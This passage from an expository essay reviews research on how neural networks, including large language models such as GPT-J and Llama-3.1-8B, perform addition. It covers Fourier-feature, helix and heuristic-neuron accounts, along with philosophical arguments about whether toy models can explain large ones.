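Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, gives the most direct reply, because it needs neither a posterior nor a growing dataset. Larsson adds equal random noise in every direction to gradient flow on a fixed loss V:

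$$dw=-\beta\,\nabla V\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB$$

Here B is the noise, and a large β corresponds to a small learning rate. Take V = w₁²w₂² and start on the w₁ axis, where the loss is zero. The noise keeps knocking w₂ slightly off zero, and the gradient then pushes w₁ at the rate

$$-2\beta w_1w_2^2=-\frac{2\beta V}{w_1}$$

The noise keeps the average of βV at ½, so the average push is −1/w₁, which points towards the origin and grows without limit as w₁ approaches zero. In the limit of large β, Larsson's argument suggests that w₁ reaches zero and stays there. The origin has the same λ as the rest of the axis but a higher multiplicity. In general, the noise should move the weights along the zero-loss set towards points with lower λ, or with higher multiplicity where λ is equal.

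Larsson derives this limiting motion but does not prove that the noisy process converges to it. The argument requires an analytic loss, which rules out ReLU networks, and noise of equal strength in every direction, which SGD does not have in general. It also starts from weights that already have zero loss. It could help explain a fall in λ at constant loss, as in Cullen and colleagues' networks, but not the stepwise rises in λ that Chen and colleagues saw as the loss fell. It also cannot explain grokking in models trained without noise, such as Musat's.

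At finite n, the formula can be inaccurate even for a Bayesian learner. In the earlier example, adding a constant of 10 to the free energy of the accurate solution would move the switch from 4,170 examples to about 4,730. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob warns that the errors can be enormous in networks with many weights.

### A cause of the stages or a sign of them?

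For a Bayesian learner with enough data, the account passes the constraint test. If two solutions have the losses and learning coefficients of the worked example, the posterior's preference must switch from one to the other as the amount of data grows, whatever the network computes. This constraint doesn't extend to training by gradient descent, where the expected switch from pentagon to hexagon didn't occur.

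The direction test is harder to pass for stages of training. When Chen and colleagues' network starts to represent a sixth input, three more numbers have to take particular values, which is why λ rises by 1.5. Similarly, λ may change during language model training because induction heads are forming. Under gradient flow, the gradient at the current weights alone determines how they change, so the volume of good weights around them has no separate effect. Noise can give λ a causal role, as in Larsson's example, because it moves the weights around the surrounding region.

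Experiments could separate the two roles by changing λ and checking whether the network then learns a different solution. *Patterning* (2026) takes a step towards this by treating λ as a target for intervention. It is hard to change λ without also changing the gradients, and if both change, it is unclear which affected the outcome. Varying only the noise, while keeping the loss and starting weights fixed, would avoid this problem. If λ acts through noise, runs with more noise should reach low-λ solutions sooner, and runs without noise should not be biased towards them.

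## Addition in large language models

Large language models can add, although their training consists mostly of predicting the next token in ordinary text. They do ordinary rather than modular addition, so 60 + 80 is 140, not 27 as it would be modulo 113. Explanations from small networks would matter far beyond modular arithmetic if they also covered these models, so researchers have looked for the same waves inside language models.

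### Fast and slow waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, further trained GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion weights, on addition questions with numbers up to 260. It then answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly. They measured how much each layer contributed to the score of each possible answer, and found that these contributions rise and fall in waves along the number line. For 15 + 93, slow waves raise the scores of all numbers near 108. Fast waves, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, raise the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by the period. The five strongest waves were enough to pick out 108.

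They then filtered waves out of the model. Removing the slow waves from the layers of neurons cut accuracy to 36%, and the wrong answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Removing the fast waves from the attention layers cut accuracy to 78%, with errors smaller than 6. Removing slow waves from the attention layers, or fast waves from the layers of neurons, made little difference.

The cosine formula accounts for this pattern. Suppose a model scores each answer by adding four equally strong cosines, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100:

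| Distance from the right answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |

The fast waves separate the right answer from its neighbours much more clearly than the slow wave does. Among nearby wrong answers, those off by 10 score highest. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, four worked examples and then a sum, 93% of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10. So were all the wrong answers they collected from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But a person who adds in columns and slips in the tens column makes the same kind of error, so this is weak evidence about how those two models add, and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect their weights.

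### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B without training them further. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models were 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% accurate. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated each model's internal state for a number *a* using nine quantities, which are *a* itself and the cosine and sine of *a* at periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a generalised helix because a line and a circle together make a helix.

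To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the internal state for that number with the helix for the right one, and measured how far the score of the right answer rose. They compared this with other replacements, each at the layer where it worked best:

| Replacement state | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| The model's actual state for the right number | 8.34 |
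| Helix | 7.21 |
| Nine strongest directions in the data | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not produce this result, so the 86% isn't merely due to the helix having nine adjustable quantities. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix recovered only 66%, which suggests the model also stores numbers in some other way.

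Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds by the clock method. Attention heads copy the helices that represent the two numbers to the last position in the prompt, the neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Replacing the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons with fitted waves kept about 75% of the performance they got with the real inputs.

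The helix does well on the component test, and better than the clock. A helix for a + b shows that the model has computed the sum, but not that it did so by rotation, since a lookup table could also take two helices as input and output a third. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that they could not isolate the step in which the model would apply the trigonometric identities. They also found that the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

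### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, and found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the arithmetic in Llama-3-8B. They then plotted when each of these neurons was active. One neuron active for 226 − 68 responds whenever the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond when a number is even, when the two numbers are equal, or when the result has a particular remainder. Each slightly raises the right answer's score, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, and could match 91% of the important neurons to at least one.

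Removing the neurons for one heuristic reduced accuracy more on sums that matched the heuristic than on other sums, as the account predicts. Another prediction failed. If a model gets a sum wrong because too few heuristics apply to it, the sums it gets wrong should have fewer matching neurons than the sums it gets right, but on average they had more. The matching neurons contributed slightly less to the right answer on the failed sums, but this hardly explains why the model gets one sum wrong and another right.

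Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of heuristic by looking at the neurons, and acknowledge that human preconceptions may have shaped the choice. Some of the types can also describe neurons that follow a wave. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), a follow-up, lists remainders and numerical ranges among the types. A cosine of period 5 that peaks at multiples of 5 falls to 0.31 one step away and −0.81 two steps away, so a neuron that follows it will look like a detector of multiples of 5. A neuron that follows a slower wave can look like a detector of a numerical range, because the wave stays near its peak for several consecutive numbers. Nikankin and colleagues accept that some heuristics may rely on Fourier features, and object only to treating those features as the whole mechanism.

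*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, by dividing its internal activity into interpretable parts called features. An online review of the paper describes an addition feature that works like an entry in a lookup table. It responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it makes answers ending in 5 more likely. For 36 + 59, this leaves 85, 95 and 105 all possible, so another part of the model has to supply the approximate size, much as slow waves do in GPT-2-XL.

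With two neurons per entry, a table for addition modulo 113 needs 25,538 neurons, but a table for adding last digits, which is addition modulo 10, needs only 200. Avoiding the table would therefore save a large model few neurons, and nothing in the mathematics requires it to add last digits by rotation.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiments so far. Asked "what month is six months after August?", Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it arranges the months in a circle and could be expected to rotate through twelve positions, as a small network would.

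Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying internal values from the question about months into an ordinary addition prompt, which tended to make the model answer 14. Values copied from questions whose sums were 9 and 21 gave different numbers, even though both answers are September. They found the circle of months where the model reads the word "August", but could not find it where the model does the addition. The method also explains some mistakes. When the model named the wrong month, it had often computed the right sum but failed to convert it to a month.

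Sometimes the copied values produced 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues found waves with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all repeat after 100, so this error is expected. They suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds in these questions because the sums are always small.

In Llama, 28 neurons in one layer do much of the adding for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition problems from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, and many of the 28 use one weighted sum for each of the two numbers being added in questions about dates and times. For instance, one neuron combines a signal that the starting hour is a multiple of 5 with a signal that the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5.

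Taken alone, that neuron is a heuristic, but the outputs of all the neurons with period 5 add up to an arrow that points to the correct position on a circle of five. Nikankin and colleagues described what single neurons respond to, and Kantamneni and Tegmark described what groups of neurons produce, so both descriptions may be correct, much as in the dispute over cosets and representations.

This settles the dispute for part of one model. In ordinary sums, all 28 neurons respond to a mixture of both numbers, so there is no longer a neat division into two signals. To steer the model towards another answer, Feucht and colleagues had to make the waves ten times as strong, which suggests that later layers also use other information. They don't explain how the model turns 14 into February.

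Language models use further methods to add longer numbers. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, reviews work by Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. It also reviews work by Wen and colleagues, who trace errors in ten-digit sums to a noisy carry signal. Those errors tend to be off by one rather than by ten. The question of how a language model adds may therefore have several answers, even for a single model.

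### When a toy model explains

Leaving out almost everything about a language model doesn't by itself disqualify a small network as an explanation. In 2014 the philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued that a model can explain a real system even if it gets nearly all the details wrong. Their example is a lattice gas, in which identical particles hop between the points of a grid and collide according to simple rules. Water molecules don't move this way, but on a large scale the lattice gas flows through a pipe as water does, fastest in the middle.

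The lattice gas does more than resemble a fluid. It explains the fluid's behaviour because physicists can show that the details of the particles stop mattering on a large scale, provided that collisions conserve momentum and a few other conditions hold. Batterman and Rice call this kind of model minimal. Similarly, the total of 1,000 dice and the total of 1,000 coin flips both follow a bell curve because, by the central limit theorem, only the mean and spread of a single throw affect the shape of the total.

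Lange objected in 2015 that this account doesn't give explanations a direction. If the lattice gas explains water because the same large-scale behaviour holds for both, water should explain the lattice gas equally well. He also argued that showing why the other details are irrelevant means identifying features that the model and the real system share, although Batterman and Rice had denied that shared features provide the explanation. His second point also applies to networks, so someone who wants to explain a language model by a small network should say which features the two share and show that those features are sufficient.

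Nobody seems to have shown this for addition, and several experiments suggest that the omitted details do matter. In the clearest one, Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2-XL on addition alone, from random weights. It reached 94.4% accuracy and had no Fourier features. The pretrained model had the same design and task, so its earlier training on text made the difference. A smaller version of GPT-2 reached only 54% from random weights, but 100% when they gave it number embeddings from a model trained on text.

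The waves in language models also seem to have a different origin. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language-trained system they examined, including word lists that predate large language models. They found the same periods in counts of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. Addition modulo 113 doesn't single out any frequency, so the theorem about the largest margin can't explain why language models favour these periods.

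Waves in the embeddings also don't guarantee that a model can use them. Fu and colleagues prove that embeddings can contain a strong wave of period 10 even when the last digit can't be read from them. Their construction places a number at A times its last digit plus B times its number of tens. The strength of the wave depends only on A. But if A and B are both 1, 19 and 28 are both placed at 10, even though their last digits differ.

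This happens in practice too. When Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the same text, a simple classifier could usually read the last digit from a transformer's embeddings. With an LSTM, an older type of network, the classifier did no better than chance, although the LSTM's wave of period 10 was stronger. The data, the optimiser and the way the model splits numbers into tokens also affected the result. These are the kinds of detail that someone would have to show to be irrelevant. Fu and colleagues criticise earlier researchers, including Nanda and colleagues, for inferring modular structure from waves alone. This is unfair to Nanda and colleagues, who also removed the waves and measured how much worse the network performed.

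*Assign and Add* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in a model that learned a harder task, modular addition in which variables could stand for numbers. But that model was still deliberately trained to do modular arithmetic.

The algebra carries over to large language models better than the account of training does, because it holds regardless of how the waves arose. But waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 determine the answer only up to multiples of 100.

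### A mechanics of learning

A general theory of training could supply the missing argument about which details matter. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in April, argue that such a theory is emerging. They point to five bodies of work:

- simplified cases that researchers can solve exactly, such as deep linear networks
- limits that simplify training, such as infinitely wide networks
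- simple empirical laws, such as scaling laws
- theories of settings such as the learning rate, which can let engineers carry good values from small models to large ones
- behaviour that recurs across many networks and tasks

Simon and colleagues call the theory learning mechanics because training resembles motion. The weights move through a space, and gradients act like forces. Researchers know the rule of motion exactly and can record every weight at every step, which physicists can rarely do with the particles in a fluid. In their view, networks are hard to understand because they are complex. They expect the theory to predict averages over many weights in typical cases, and they want it to start from the basic rules of training and make claims that experiments could refute.

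Simon and colleagues concede that theory still plays little part in everyday engineering, that the data networks learn from have resisted simple description, and that the theory they have in mind will not describe everything about a network. They compare this theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, so explaining how Llama-3.1-8B gets from August to February would be mainly a task for mechanistic interpretability. They also reply to critics who think that a fundamental theory is impossible or unimportant. Jeffares and van der Schaar want research on grokking to test a broad theory of this kind.

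Simon and colleagues also concede that they expect learning mechanics to break down in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases". A network that adds modulo 113 is both small and handcrafted. If the theory doesn't cover this network, it can't be used to show that the network and a large language model behave alike for the same reasons.

The fifth body of work comes closest to what Batterman and Rice require. Simon and colleagues compare it with the study of universality in physics, where physicists use renormalisation to calculate which details stop mattering at large scales. For networks, they mainly list observations, such as similar representations in different models. They say that shared behaviour helps to identify what needs explaining, which is a weaker claim than saying it explains anything. Caution is sensible because the LSTM's waves looked like a transformer's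 but did not make the last digit readable.

### Unity under special conditions

The philosopher Freeborn argues in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* that networks usually handle different parts of a task by separate, unconnected means. Large networks can fit data in many ways, and gradient descent tends to find a patchwork of local solutions before it finds a general rule. Once the patchwork fits the training data, the loss no longer drives the network to change. Freeborn concludes that a unified solution generally requires both some pressure towards simplicity and a task with a simple rule that the network can represent.

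Freeborn's main example is modular addition. Before grokking, how the network handles one pair of numbers has no bearing on how it handles another. Afterwards, it uses one method for every pair. Freeborn connects this with Philip Kitcher's view that science explains by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument. His contrasting example is the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models. He argues that these models are under no particular pressure to simplify their arithmetic, and that they break numbers into pieces that hide the structure of addition.

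Freeborn writes that a network trained without weight decay stays in the memorising phase indefinitely, and cites Power and colleagues, but their best-known run generalised without it. A weaker version of his claim could still be true if the tendency towards larger margins can replace weight decay.

His point about numbers being split into pieces doesn't fit the evidence either. Nikankin and colleagues used only numbers that the models store as single tokens. In models trained from scratch on addition, Fu and colleagues found that splitting numbers across several tokens led to circular representations, because the model then had to add modulo 1,000 to produce each token. With single tokens, whether these representations appeared depended on the optimiser.

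Llama-3.1-8B is hard to place on either side of Freeborn's contrast. It uses the same few neurons to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours, which is the kind of reuse Kitcher had in mind. But Feucht and colleagues found that it names the right month only 82% of the time when adding up to twelve months, and that it fails at arithmetic modulo 12 when asked to do it directly.
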